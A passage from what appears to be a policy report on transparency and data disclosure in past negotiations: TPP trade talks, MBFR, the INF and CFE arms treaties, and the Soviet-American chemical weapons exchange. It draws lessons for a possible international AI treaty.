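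| During the talks | Negotiating documents, including classified ones | Any member of Congress on request, staff with security clearances as appropriate, and advisory committee members for the sectors they represent |
| At least 180 days before signature | Proposals that could change American law on dumped or subsidised imports | Two congressional committees |
| At least 90 days before signature | The details of the agreement as it then stands | The International Trade Commission, a federal agency that estimates its economic effects |
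| At least 60 days before signature | The full text | The public |
| Within 105 days after signature | The Commission's estimate | The president, Congress and the public |

Under the 2015 law, the US Trade Representative, who leads trade talks for the president, must also accredit selected members of Congress as official advisers to the delegation, consult them immediately before initialling an agreement, and brief the advisory groups more often as talks near their end. The law entitles senior members of both parties to be included. Harding also put two senators on his delegation in 1921, but he chose them himself and could have left them out.

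The advisory committees are harder to defend. Their members give negotiators technical advice and can warn them about clauses that would not work. But business has held most of the seats, although labour and environmental groups have some. Companies that a rule would affect can therefore read the draft while most of their critics cannot. A government that relied on cleared advisers for an AI treaty would probably turn first to the companies that build frontier systems or make chips, because they employ many of the people who understand the subject. If it cleared nobody else, those companies would have a large advantage in shaping the text.

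The 60-day rule lets everyone else read the agreement before the president signs. In their summary of the bill, the House Rules Committee Democrats say that the timetable lets Americans "learn what the agreement would do before a vote". It does much less to help them change the agreement, because the negotiators have usually made their last trades by the time the text is ready to publish. If the United States then asks to reopen one clause, other governments may ask to reopen clauses of their own.

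The TPP talks ended on 5 October 2015, about three months after the law took effect, so most of its early steps came too late to apply to them. The 12 governments released the text on 5 November and signed it 91 days later, on 4 February 2016. In May the International Trade Commission estimated that the agreement would raise American real income by only about 0.2 per cent by 2032. Both main candidates in that year's presidential election opposed the deal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* explains that an agreement requiring changes in American law can take effect in the United States only through legislation. President Obama never sent Congress the necessary bill, and President Trump withdrew from the TPP during his first week in office, in January 2017.

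### How people judge a secret negotiation

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of secrecy better than these cases, because researchers can keep the agreement the same and change only how governments negotiated it. Juhl and Hilpert ran such an experiment in July 2017 with 2,575 members of a representative German online panel. Half read about an invented trade agreement between the EU and Australia that would probably help the German economy but might increase air pollution. The other half read about an environmental agreement, also with one benefit and one drawback.

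Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to three groups of about 430. One group learned nothing about the negotiations. Another read that the public had full access and that all proposals went online immediately. The last read that the public had no access and that the results went online only after the talks had finished. Everyone then rated the agreement from 1 ("very bad") to 6 ("very good"). Their statistical model gives these chances of a favourable rating, meaning 4 or higher:

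| | No information about the talks | Open talks | Secret talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trade agreement** | 44% | 56% | 36% |
| **Environmental agreement** | 76% | 76% | 57% |

Open talks did about 20 percentage points better than secret ones for both agreements. Openness raised support for the trade deal above the level it had when people knew nothing about the talks, but it made no difference to the environmental deal, which was already popular. Averaged across both subjects and both comparison groups, secrecy reduced the chance of a favourable rating by 15.9 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 12.1 to 19.8. (The paper calls this "almost 16 percent", but the figure is a difference in percentage points.)

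The secret condition resembles the TPP, where the public received an official text only after the talks had ended. On this evidence, publishing a finished text does not remove the suspicion that closed talks create. But the experiment held the terms constant, so it cannot show whether secrecy would have produced a better agreement that voters liked more. Respondents also heard no politicians arguing about the deal and were given no reason for the secrecy.

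*Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (Myrick, 2023) reports that public acceptance of secrecy depends on the government's reason for it. In a survey experiment with American adults, Myrick first measured attitudes to secrecy in security and economic agreements, then randomly varied the government's justification. The justifications included improving the chance of success, protecting sensitive information, and expected criticism from opponents at home or abroad. Respondents generally disliked secrecy, but found it more acceptable when it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable when the government wanted to avoid domestic criticism.

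A government could honestly say that it was withholding the locations of its AI data centres to protect sensitive information. If it gave the same reason for withholding a draft text, voters might well suspect that its real aim was to keep them from seeing the draft.

### Whether secrecy explains the failures

Public disapproval does not necessarily stop ratification, and secrecy may make ratification easier. Good Authority reported a survey of political scientists taken during the TPP talks. Of the 34 who answered the question, 21 thought secrecy made American ratification more likely, and only a handful disagreed. Several said opponents would find it harder to organise against an unpopular clause they could not see. The respondents split evenly on whether secrecy would get the United States a better deal, with 10 of 33 on each side and the rest undecided.

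The experts' answers are weak evidence. The researchers invited 78 people and received 40 replies, and the experts' estimates of the TPP's chances varied widely. On average, they thought a leak more than 60 days before the vote would make approval only slightly less likely. Still, their reasoning is compatible with the German experiment. Secrecy can make many voters a little more suspicious while denying a few organised groups the clauses they need for a campaign, and those groups may matter more to a legislator deciding how to vote.

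Ratified agreements also give reason to doubt that secrecy is the main cause of failure. Governments have negotiated most trade agreements in confidence, so most of those that fail will have been confidential too. In February 2011 the European Parliament approved a trade agreement with South Korea by 465 votes to 128, although the negotiators had not published drafts during the talks. The same Parliament rejected ACTA 17 months later. ACTA dealt with the internet, and the EU signed it eight days after Wikipedia and other websites shut down for a day to protest against an American anti-piracy bill. That campaign had already led many people to see copyright enforcement as a threat to free speech.

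The EU's agreement with Canada, CETA, is some evidence against the idea that openness helps ratification. The EU negotiated it more secretly than TTIP and published the mandate only after the talks had ended. CETA also drew large protests, but the European Parliament approved it in February 2017 by 408 votes to 254, and most of it took effect provisionally that September. Several national parliaments were slower to ratify it. Secrecy may have contributed to their doubts, but disputes over investor protection are enough to explain much of the delay, since CETA contained the same kind of provisions that Germans disliked in TTIP.

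The TPP is the closest comparison, because 12 countries negotiated the same text under the same confidentiality. Japan and New Zealand ratified it even though the United States was leaving. The 11 remaining countries then suspended 22 provisions, many of which the United States had wanted, and signed the rest as a new agreement in March 2018. It entered into force that December, after six of them had ratified it. Their legislatures had seen no more of the original talks than Congress had, and some had probably seen less, so American election politics explains the different result in the United States better than secrecy does.

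The 60-day rule was tested again under Trump, whose administration published the text of its new agreement with Mexico and Canada on 30 September 2018 and signed it 61 days later. Democrats won control of the House of Representatives in the meantime and refused to approve the deal without stronger rules on labour and enforcement, among other changes. In December 2019, Mexico and Canada agreed to revise it. The House then passed the implementing bill by 385 votes to 41, and the Senate by 89 to 10. Congress had given up its right to amend the bill, but the House majority could still delay a vote until the three governments changed the agreement. The TPP's supporters would have had to persuade 11 other governments to agree to such changes.

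## Troop and missile counts, 1973–1991: data withheld until signature

Trade negotiators usually knew one another's tariffs, but NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had to guess at the size of each other's armies. In 1973 they began talks on troops in central Europe and tried to agree on troop counts before concluding a treaty. After 16 years they had no treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged full missile inventories when they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987, with few ill effects. The 22 states that signed the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in 1990 also exchanged data at signature, but by then the Soviet Union had moved some 57,000 weapons out of the area the treaty covered.

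### Sixteen years of disagreement about troop numbers

In January 1973, 12 NATO and seven Warsaw Pact states began talks in Vienna on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR), mainly of troops in central Europe. In August 1976 a briefing by the CIA (1976) put the Pact's ground forces in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia at 950,000 men and NATO's in West Germany and the Low Countries at 790,000. The Pact's own figure, presented that June, is usually given as about 805,000.

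NATO wanted both alliances to come down to a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops, so the size of the Eastern cut depended on whose count was right:

| | Ground troops | Cut needed to reach 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **NATO** | 790,000 | 90,000 |
| **Warsaw Pact, Western estimate** | 950,000 | 250,000 |
| **Warsaw Pact, its own figure** | 805,000 | 105,000 |

The Pact would have had to withdraw almost three soldiers for every NATO soldier based on the Western estimate, but by its own figure the two alliances were already nearly equal. It could hardly accept NATO's count without accepting NATO's case for unequal cuts. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe*, the Soviet delegation objected even to the word "balanced" in the name of the talks.

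Neither side could prove its count. A 1973 NATO working paper took its figures for Pact personnel from tables of organisation, which show how many people a unit is supposed to have. The counts also depended on definitions. The CIA (1973) added 2,000 men to its estimate of Pact ground forces after revising its figures for air defence units, and left internal security personnel out of its MBFR totals. The two alliances also disagreed about inspections, which could have been used to count troops in their barracks.

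In December 1985 the West offered to put the data dispute aside. The United States and the Soviet Union would make small initial cuts, and intensive monitoring would then help establish an agreed database. The Warsaw Pact refused because it thought, with some justification, that the inspections required too much disclosure for such a limited agreement.

In its history of the talks, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*, the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee judged the data dispute to be the main obstacle to agreement. But some governments also had reasons to keep talking without a result. The Nixon administration used the prospect of negotiated cuts to resist Senator Mike Mansfield's proposal to bring American troops home unilaterally. The participants ended the talks in February 1989. Their experience suggests that requiring agreement on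 data first is risky when the data largely determine who must give up what.

### INF: a full inventory at signature

The INF Treaty, which President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States had presented a draft text and a detailed verification plan in March 1987. By July, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to exchange data and admit inspectors.

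The two governments put their inventories in a memorandum, which the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) described to the Senate as an integral part of the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* gives these totals for intermediate-range missiles, the longer-range of the two classes that the treaty banned:

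| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Deployed missiles** | 429 | 470 |
| **Non-deployed missiles** | 260 | 356 |
| **All missiles** | 689 | 826 |
| **Deployed launchers** | 214 | 484 |
| **Non-deployed launchers** | 68 | 124 |

The memorandum also included diagrams of the sites, and inspectors could enter every building within the boundaries shown. In July and August 1988, after the treaty entered into force, they carried out baseline inspections to compare the declared numbers with what was at the sites. Harahan (2019) records in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* that the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles in May 1991, and that the leaders of the American and Soviet teams both signed the report.

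The late exchange of data did little harm because the treaty banned the missiles everywhere. Neither country could escape its obligations by moving missiles to another region, and any hidden missile would still be illegal. The inventories also described holdings on 1 November 1987, five weeks before signature. A clause reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists tied the order of destruction to the mix of missiles held on that date, so that neither side could leave its ballistic missiles until last.

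The Senate voted before the baseline inspections, however, so it had to decide whether to trust Soviet figures that nobody had checked on the ground. Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican, proposed that the United States not complete ratification until the president certified the Soviet count of SS-20s. The Senate set this aside by 81 to 13, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 572* (1988). Two days later it rejected, by 89 to 9, another Helms amendment that would have let either country withdraw if the other had supplied false information (Voteview, 1988).

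### Why senators wanted the negotiating record

The most serious dispute in the Senate concerned a different treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new interpretation of the treaty that would allow more testing of space weapons. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, defended it by citing the secret record of the 1972 negotiations. Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, consulted the same record and found support for the original interpretation. A senator writing in The New York Review of Books concluded that using the record as evidence had "resolved nothing".

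Senators worried that a later president might reinterpret the INF Treaty in the same way, using documents they had never seen. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2012), they demanded the whole INF negotiating record, which took a long time to compile. Joseph Biden, a Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, had Secretary of State George Shultz present a detailed history of the talks. Time reported that Nunn invited the Soviet Union to speak out if it disagreed with the administration. Nunn's approach was more useful because it could reveal a misunderstanding between the two governments without anyone having to search years of notes.

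The demand for the record also created a difficulty for future negotiators. Delegates who expect legislators to read everything they say have the same reasons to posture or bargain off the record as delegates who meet in public. But if the record stays secret and still counts as evidence, the executive can use it to change what the legislature thought it had approved. ACTA's critics in the European Parliament objected to its vague clauses for a similar reason.

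Democrats on the Foreign Relations Committee tried to solve this problem with the Biden Condition. It asserted the Senate's right to interpret the treaty based on authoritative testimony from administration officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*. Later presidents would therefore have to respect what officials had told the Senate. Republicans objected, including some who supported the treaty. Arlen Specter complained that presidents would now negotiate one agreement with foreign governments and another with the Senate.

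Specter's objection had some merit, because the Soviet Union had not agreed to be bound by American testimony. Supporters won the vote with a compromise that removed a direct reference to the Senate's constitutional role and provided that future disputes would follow American law (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty*). The majority leader, Robert Byrd, thought the issue more important than the INF agreement. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May 1988 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 586* (1988)), just in time for Reagan to complete ratification in Moscow.

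Senators also reopened a technical point when they read the text after signature. Some argued that the treaty left the Soviet Union free to produce a key element of the SS-20. The administration rejected this reading, but its negotiators had to return to Geneva and settle the matter with irritated Soviet counterparts before Nunn would support the treaty. They might have avoided the trip if senators' staff had examined the clause in draft.

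### CFE: agreeing on ceilings before exact data

By then, Soviet leaders had become more willing to publish military data. In July 1988 the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, told his Warsaw Pact colleagues that their figures had to be truthful because the West already knew the real numbers fairly accurately. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers* calls this a significant change in the internal debate. The Pact published its figures on 30 January 1989, five weeks before the CFE talks opened. General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander, said the alliance had asked for such data "for many years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*.

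The counts still differed. The Pact said it had 59,470 tanks, more than NATO's estimate of 51,500. It put NATO's total at 30,690, almost twice the 16,424 that NATO counted. Part of the difference came from how each side treated equipment in storage. Air & Space Forces Magazine predicted that the discrepancy would be a major obstacle to the talks, as it had been in MBFR.

The talks on conventional forces went ahead despite the dispute over data. American officials considered the Warsaw Pact's figures "in the right ballpark", according to the Los Angeles Times article *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*. In May 1989 the Pact accepted equal ceilings on tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery, close to the levels NATO wanted. Once it had agreed to cut far more than NATO, it had less reason to dispute who had started with more. The delegations could then negotiate the limits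 and leave exact data until signature.

Under the final treaty, each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each state also had a national limit and had to destroy or convert any excess, based on what it held in the area at signature or at entry into force, whichever was higher. The treaty did not require a state to destroy equipment it had already moved east of the Urals.

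### What the data books showed

On 18 November 1990, the day before their leaders signed the treaty in Paris, delegates exchanged books of military data at Vienna's Hofburg Palace. Within days, many delegates suspected that the Soviet Union had declared too little.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report *The CFE Treaty* (1991) and its later chapters, archived by the Federation of American Scientists, provide the figures needed to calculate how much the later count lowered the Soviet Union's required reductions. The last two columns below subtract the Soviet limit from Soviet holdings on each date. The figures for the signature date include Moscow's later corrections and some disputed naval equipment.

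| Soviet weapons west of the Urals | July 1988 | Signature | Limit | Cut if counted in July 1988 | Cut if counted at signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tanks** | 41,580 | 21,658 | 13,150 | 28,430 | 8,508 |
| **Armoured combat vehicles** | 57,800 | 31,615 | 20,000 | 37,800 | 11,615 |
| **Artillery** | 42,400 | 15,018 | 13,175 | 29,225 | 1,843 |
| **Total** | 141,780 | 68,291 | 46,325 | 95,455 | 21,966 |

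These totals are close to the committee's own. In 1990, officials told the committee that the treaty would make the Soviet Union destroy about 100,000 pieces of equipment, but the required cut turned out to be about 23,000, including aircraft.

Moscow said it had moved 57,300 ground weapons east between about January 1989 and signature: 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces. It said it had put about 36,500 of them in storage and given the rest to military units. It also said it had destroyed or exported 10,900 items and converted 8,900 personnel carriers into vehicles that the treaty did not count.

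The relocation was legal because no treaty yet existed, and Moscow had other reasons for it. Gorbachev had announced large unilateral withdrawals in December 1988, and the new governments of Eastern Europe wanted Soviet troops to leave. Soviet officials also said they had too little storage space west of the Urals and too few facilities to destroy the equipment on schedule. The Senate committee accepted that the withdrawals explained part of the movement but thought the Soviet military also wanted to avoid destroying the weapons.

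The relocation was not a complete surprise either. Eight days before signature, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons into Asia. Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze had listed much of the equipment in a letter to Secretary of State James Baker on 13 October, according to an official history of the American inspection agency, archived by the Federation of American Scientists. But Shevardnadze also told reporters that month to expect about 76,000 Soviet ground weapons in the area at the end of the year, some 8,000 more than Moscow eventually acknowledged.

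### How much the Soviet Union failed to declare

American officials first told President Bush that the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items too low. After the intelligence agencies reviewed their evidence, Richard Kerr, the acting director of central intelligence, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in July 1991 that American estimates had roughly matched Soviet figures in mid-1988. He said that when the withdrawals accelerated in 1990, "we essentially lost our place". The first American estimate therefore included many weapons the Soviets had already withdrawn.

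Kerr also said that some weapons arrived east of the Urals a month or so after signature, and that others Moscow claimed to have eliminated were still in the treaty area. His agencies judged it most likely that the Soviet figures showed what Moscow intended to have in that area by the time the treaty entered into force. Ambassador James Woolsey, who had led the American delegation, testified that there were about 800 undeclared aircraft and 800 undeclared ground weapons. He thought there might be a few thousand more, though the evidence was weaker.

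Some critics put the undeclared total at 18,000. In additional views printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report, they argued that the Soviet Union should have to cut 37,670 items instead of 19,670. They also said the declaration was a fraud that had induced the United States to sign, which is a ground for invalidating consent under the Vienna Convention. The committee's majority thought nobody would ever be able to confirm the figure of 18,000. There is much better evidence for several thousand undeclared items, but they would explain only a small part of the fall in Soviet holdings since 1988.

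The late data also reduced the number of inspections. Each state had to admit inspectors to a percentage of its declared "objects of verification", such as regiments and depots. A Soviet ambassador had told other delegations in October to expect 1,600 of these sites, but the data books listed fewer than 1,000. In the first 120 days after entry into force, when the quota was 20 per cent, the lower count meant about 180 inspections instead of 320. The committee still considered this enough. Some experts estimated that 11 inspections would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent discrepancy at declared sites. But such inspections would not find equipment at undeclared sites or east of the Urals.

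Other governments found exemptions too. The treaty did not count weapons awaiting export, and states could correct their declarations for 90 days after signature. During that time, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria sharply increased their planned exports, to about 5,560 and 1,326 items respectively. The United States and others questioned whether these plans were consistent with normal exports, as the treaty required.

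### Seven months of delay and the June 1991 settlement

Western governments objected most strongly to a smaller group of weapons that had never left. The Soviet military had transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry and created new coastal defence units, and Moscow argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces. Together these units had 3,738 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces. The committee put the disputed total at 5,457 after adding vehicles from the missile forces and civil defence. Another passage in the inspection history, also archived by the Federation of American Scientists, gives 6,289, possibly because it uses earlier data.

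The treaty counted every weapon in the five categories unless it fell under a listed exception, and the list did not mention naval units. All 21 other signatories, including Moscow's former Warsaw Pact allies, rejected the Soviet interpretation. They agreed that the treaty should not take effect until the Soviet Union had settled the dispute, and none of them ratified it that winter or spring.

Baker and the new Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, reached a settlement on 1 June 1991, and all 22 states endorsed it in Vienna on 14 June. The Soviet Union legally bound itself to cut another 3,738 weapons, although it could withdraw some of them beyond the Urals if it destroyed an equal number there. In return, inspectors could visit naval units only through challenge inspections, which the Soviet Union could refuse. It could also keep 1,701 armoured vehicles with its missile forces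 without counting them towards the treaty's ceilings. The Soviet Union never formally gave up its interpretation of the treaty.

Moscow made only a political promise to destroy at least 14,500 of the relocated weapons, about a quarter, and not to use the rest to build a strategic reserve or store them in sets ready for new units. Biden doubted that this was legally strong enough, so the Senate committee added a condition that militarily significant breaches might justify a response under the treaty's withdrawal clause. A separate condition required the United States to seek further cuts from any state that had, according to the president's findings, declared too few weapons.

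The settlement allowed ratification to begin. Bush sent the treaty to the Senate on 9 July, Czechoslovakia became the first state to ratify it three days later, and the United States ratified it in December. The last two states, Belarus and Kazakhstan, followed in October 1992. This further delay came mostly from the breakup of the Soviet Union, whose successors had to divide its weapons and treaty obligations among themselves, and had little to do with the data.

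### Why a known counting date rewards relocation

A smaller example shows the incentive to move weapons before a count. Suppose a state has 100 tanks in an area where a treaty will allow it 40. If officials count the tanks today, it must destroy 60. If everyone knows that the count will take place in a year, it can move 50 tanks elsewhere, declare the remaining 50 and destroy 10, which leaves it with 90. Relocation is worthwhile whenever it costs less than the tanks are worth to the state, and a longer negotiation gives it more time to move them. Reassigning tanks to an exempt service has the same effect and does not require moving them.

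The CFE negotiators could have counted weapons as of an earlier date. Mid-1988 was a plausible choice because American and Soviet figures roughly agreed and Gorbachev had not yet announced his withdrawals. A tank sent to Siberia in 1990 would still have counted toward the number the Soviet Union had to cut. The Soviet Union might well have refused, because it would have had to eliminate about 95,000 ground weapons. It would also have needed credit for weapons it had already destroyed. Otherwise, the rule would have penalised it for disarming early.

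Inspectors can't check past holdings directly, so a backdated baseline depends on satellite images, production records or older declarations. It also works less well if governments expect it, because they can start moving equipment before talks begin. The best date is before states had much reason to prepare for a limit. That date might have to be earlier for AI chips, which are far easier to ship than tanks. If the treaty required percentage cuts instead of a fixed ceiling, a past date also wouldn't stop states from exaggerating their holdings, as they did with farm tariffs.

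CFE contained a partial remedy. It used the higher of the counts at signature and at entry into force, so states gained nothing by moving weapons between those dates. Negotiators could have included an earlier count too, but only if states had disclosed usable data at that time. They could also have asked for a freeze on transfers when the talks opened, but that would have been awkward in 1989, when NATO and several East European governments wanted Soviet forces to go home. A rule that let troops leave but still counted their heavy equipment would have suited them better.

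If the CFE Treaty had covered all of each state's territory, as the INF Treaty did, moving weapons east of the Urals would not have exempted them. But this would also have opened much more of the Soviet Union to inspection, and probably North America, which the CFE area excluded. The Senate committee thought the only practical alternative had been to negotiate faster. That might have kept more weapons subject to the treaty, but the delegations did not even agree on the definition of a tank until June 1990.

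Earlier monitoring would have helped under any of these rules. Kerr told the senators that with inspection rights, his agencies could have followed the Soviet withdrawals much more precisely. The signatories had agreed to apply the data exchange provisionally from the day they signed, but inspections could not begin until the treaty entered into force. In 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to exchange data on their chemical weapons stockpiles in two phases, the first well before any treaty.

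## The Soviet-American chemical weapons exchange, 1989–1994: data disclosed in two phases

James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze signed the Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on 23 September 1989. It is the closest precedent for staged disclosure before a multilateral treaty. Some 40 states in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva were then negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons, and the Soviet and American governments wanted to check each other's figures before committing themselves to it. They exchanged the first set of data on time. The second exchange came more than a year after they signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by then a Russian chemist had revealed a nerve agent that the government in Moscow had never declared.

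### A total from Moscow, locations from Washington

The Soviet Union first acknowledged that it had chemical weapons in 1987. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) records its declared total as about 50,000 agent tons, which counts the chemicals but not the shells and bombs that hold them. The United States disclosed where it kept its weapons, what types it had and what percentage of them each site held, but it gave no total. Outside estimates put its stockpile at about 30,000 agent tons.

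In Geneva, each government asked for the kind of information it had already given. Soviet delegates stressed the importance of declaring totals, while the Americans stressed locations.

Both had also begun to show foreigners some of their sites. In 1983 the United States invited delegates to see how it destroyed chemical weapons at Tooele, Utah. The Soviet Union did not take part, but it accepted a separate invitation in November 1987. That year it showed delegates its standard chemical munitions and a mobile destruction unit at Shikhany, a military site in southern Russia.

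Other governments also volunteered data, and many declared that they had no chemical weapons. West Germany, on behalf of a group of Western countries, proposed that states report how many weapons sites and relevant industrial plants they had, so that negotiators could estimate how many inspectors the treaty would need and what they would cost. The industrial figures were hard to collect because Western governments often had no legal power to make companies report them and relied on trade associations. Governments preparing declarations about privately owned AI data centres could have the same difficulty unless they first passed reporting laws.

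### What each phase required

The memorandum took its definitions and most of its reporting format from the draft Convention, so the two governments were practicing the declarations that every party would have to make within 30 days of the Convention entering into force.

| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Data by 31 December 1989, visits starting by 30 June 1990 | Data at least four months before initialling of the Convention |
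| **Stockpile** | Total in agent tons, types of agent, and each storage site's share | Detailed inventory of every storage site, with quantities |
| **Facilities** | Precise locations of storage, production and destruction sites | Capacity of production plants, plans for destroying weapons and plants, and all development sites used since 1946 |
| **Access** | Visits to military sites and two industrial chemical plants, all chosen by the host | Before initialling, inspections of up to five declared sites and five challenge inspections; during ratification, up to five more challenge inspections |

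A challenge inspection could go to an undeclared site of the inspecting side's choice, with some limits outside the two countries' own territory.

The two sides disclosed the precise locations of their stockpiles in the first phase, although locations are usually more sensitive than totals. Exchanging both gave each side something new, because the Soviet Union had already published a total and the United States had published its locations. Each side could temporarily withhold the locations of sites that together held no more than 2 per cent of its stockpile. The United States wanted this exception to avoid revealing details of its weapons in West Germany.

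Phase II was to begin only when both governments formally acknowledged that they might initial the Convention within four months. They would use those months to inspect each other's sites, so that neither had to accept the final text based on unchecked figures. Each could also ask for updated data while their legislatures considered the treaty. This provision would have put the Senate in a better position than in 1988, when it approved the INF Treaty before inspectors had checked the Soviet inventory on site.

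### What the first exchange contributed

The two governments exchanged their Phase I data in Washington on 29 December 1989. Each had promised not to divulge the other's data without consent. A released draft of the American submission, *Phase I Data Pertaining to the Memorandum of Understanding*, lists sarin, VX, mustard, lewisite and components for binary weapons, which mix two chemicals to make the finished agent. The draft appears to be marked "secret" but releasable to the Soviet Union. Censors seem to have removed the total from the public copy, so American citizens could not see a figure that Soviet officials had received.

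After the Convention took effect, Russia declared about 40,000 metric tons of chemical agent and the United States just under 28,000. The Soviet figure of 1987 was approximate, so the difference between it and Russia's declaration is not in itself evidence of concealment.

The exchange appears to have helped the wider negotiation. In February 1990, both governments submitted papers from their Wyoming meeting to the Conference on Disarmament, according to its document list (1990), so other delegations could study the procedures, though not the data. In June the two countries agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stockpiles without waiting for the Convention. The preamble to that agreement, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), refers to the Wyoming memorandum. The two countries would have found it harder to agree on equal low stockpiles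 without knowing how much each had to destroy.

The bilateral agreement never entered into force, but the prospect of bilateral inspections affected the Convention. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996) explains that negotiators added a provision to avoid duplicate inspections, mainly with the United States and Russia in mind. France had opposed early declaration of stockpile locations but had withdrawn its objection by February 1990. The timing suggests that the Soviet-American exchange may have influenced France, but Bernauer does not connect the two.

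The first phase could do little to settle how challenge inspections would work, which was the hardest question about verification. In 1989 delegations still disagreed about what should happen if a host offered less than full access and the inspecting state rejected the offer. Phase I visits could not test this because the hosts chose the sites. Negotiators had to learn from practice inspections instead, and at least 12 governments, including those of Egypt, India and the Soviet Union, reported on these in the first eight months of 1990.

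Under the final rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state cannot refuse a challenge inspection, but it can protect confidential information unrelated to the treaty. The treaty's Executive Council can cancel a frivolous or abusive request.

### A second phase after signature

The Conference completed the Convention in September 1992, and it opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993. To follow the memorandum's order, the United States and Russia would have had to exchange Phase II data by about May 1992. They signed updated implementation documents only in January 1994 and completed the exchange that June, 17 months after the Convention opened for signature, according to FAS's *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996). Each side then had the right to five inspections: two routine, two challenge and one trial challenge. The original plan had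 allowed for ten before initialling and five more during ratification.

The breakup of the Soviet Union in December 1991 probably explains some of the delay, but the memorandum also had a weakness. Phase II depended on a joint announcement by two governments, while the Convention's timetable depended on some 40, and the memorandum did not require the two to make the announcement before accepting the text. They could have refused to sign until they had finished the inspections, but then either one could have held up a worldwide treaty by delaying its data.

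The inspections came too late to change the treaty's text, but they gave practical experience to the commission in The Hague that was preparing the Convention's inspection system. The new data also arrived while the Senate was considering the treaty, which President Clinton had submitted in November 1993.

### The agent that Moscow did not declare

Vil Mirzayanov had worked at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons. In September 1992, less than two weeks after negotiators reached agreement in Geneva, he revealed in *Moscow News* that the Soviet Union had secretly developed a binary nerve agent code-named Novichok ("newcomer").

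In *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas*, Moynihan (1994) placed in the Congressional Record an article by the journalist David Wise, who had interviewed Mirzayanov for more than ten hours. Wise reported that Novichok was eight to ten times as powerful as anything in the American arsenal. Mirzayanov told him that Russia had about 60,000 tons of chemical weapons in total but had not developed Novichok in large quantities. Mirzayanov doubted that Russia intended to disclose Novichok or another new nerve agent, Agent 33.

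Other scientists from the institute told a reporter writing in the NZ Herald that research on Novichok began in 1987, though some other accounts date it earlier. The institute had tested the agent at Shikhany, where foreign delegates had inspected the standard munitions in 1987. Western experts were at first sceptical of the scientists' claims.

Russian security officers arrested Mirzayanov on 22 October 1992 and held him for 11 days. Chemical weapons were not on the official list of state secrets, and the prime minister added them retroactively in March 1993. A closed trial began in January 1994, but prosecutors dropped all charges on 11 March. Waller (2016) observed that the government could easily have exposed the scientists if they were lying, but chose to prosecute them for revealing secrets. The prosecution is good evidence that the programme existed, though it does not establish how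 much Novichok Russia had or whether work continued.

Russia has since disputed Mirzayanov's account. In 2018, according to the state news agency TASS, its foreign ministry claimed that he had no real knowledge of developing toxic chemicals and had based his formula on data from an American institute. That claim is hard to reconcile with the decision to put him on trial. In a paper on the website of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Convention, Russia also said that the visits of 1990–92 had raised no questions about undeclared stocks or production plants. That may be true, but it is weak evidence, because each host had decided what its visitors would see.

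The omission affected the treaty as well as the data. The Convention's broad definition of chemical weapons covers new agents, so Novichok was illegal from the start. But the treaty's lists of specific chemicals determine much of what states must report and what inspectors routinely check, and negotiators finished these lists before they knew about Novichok. The parties did not agree to add Novichok agents until November 2019 (UNIDIR, 2022), after one was used in an attack in Britain.

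### How the doubts reached the Senate

In March 1994, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, asked the government and the Senate to pursue the questions Mirzayanov had raised while they considered ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention. That June, CIA director James Woolsey testified on the Convention before the Foreign Relations Committee. Press reports the next day said American officials thought Russia was not being honest in its chemical weapons data. The Senate put off its vote that year while the administration sought answers from Moscow.

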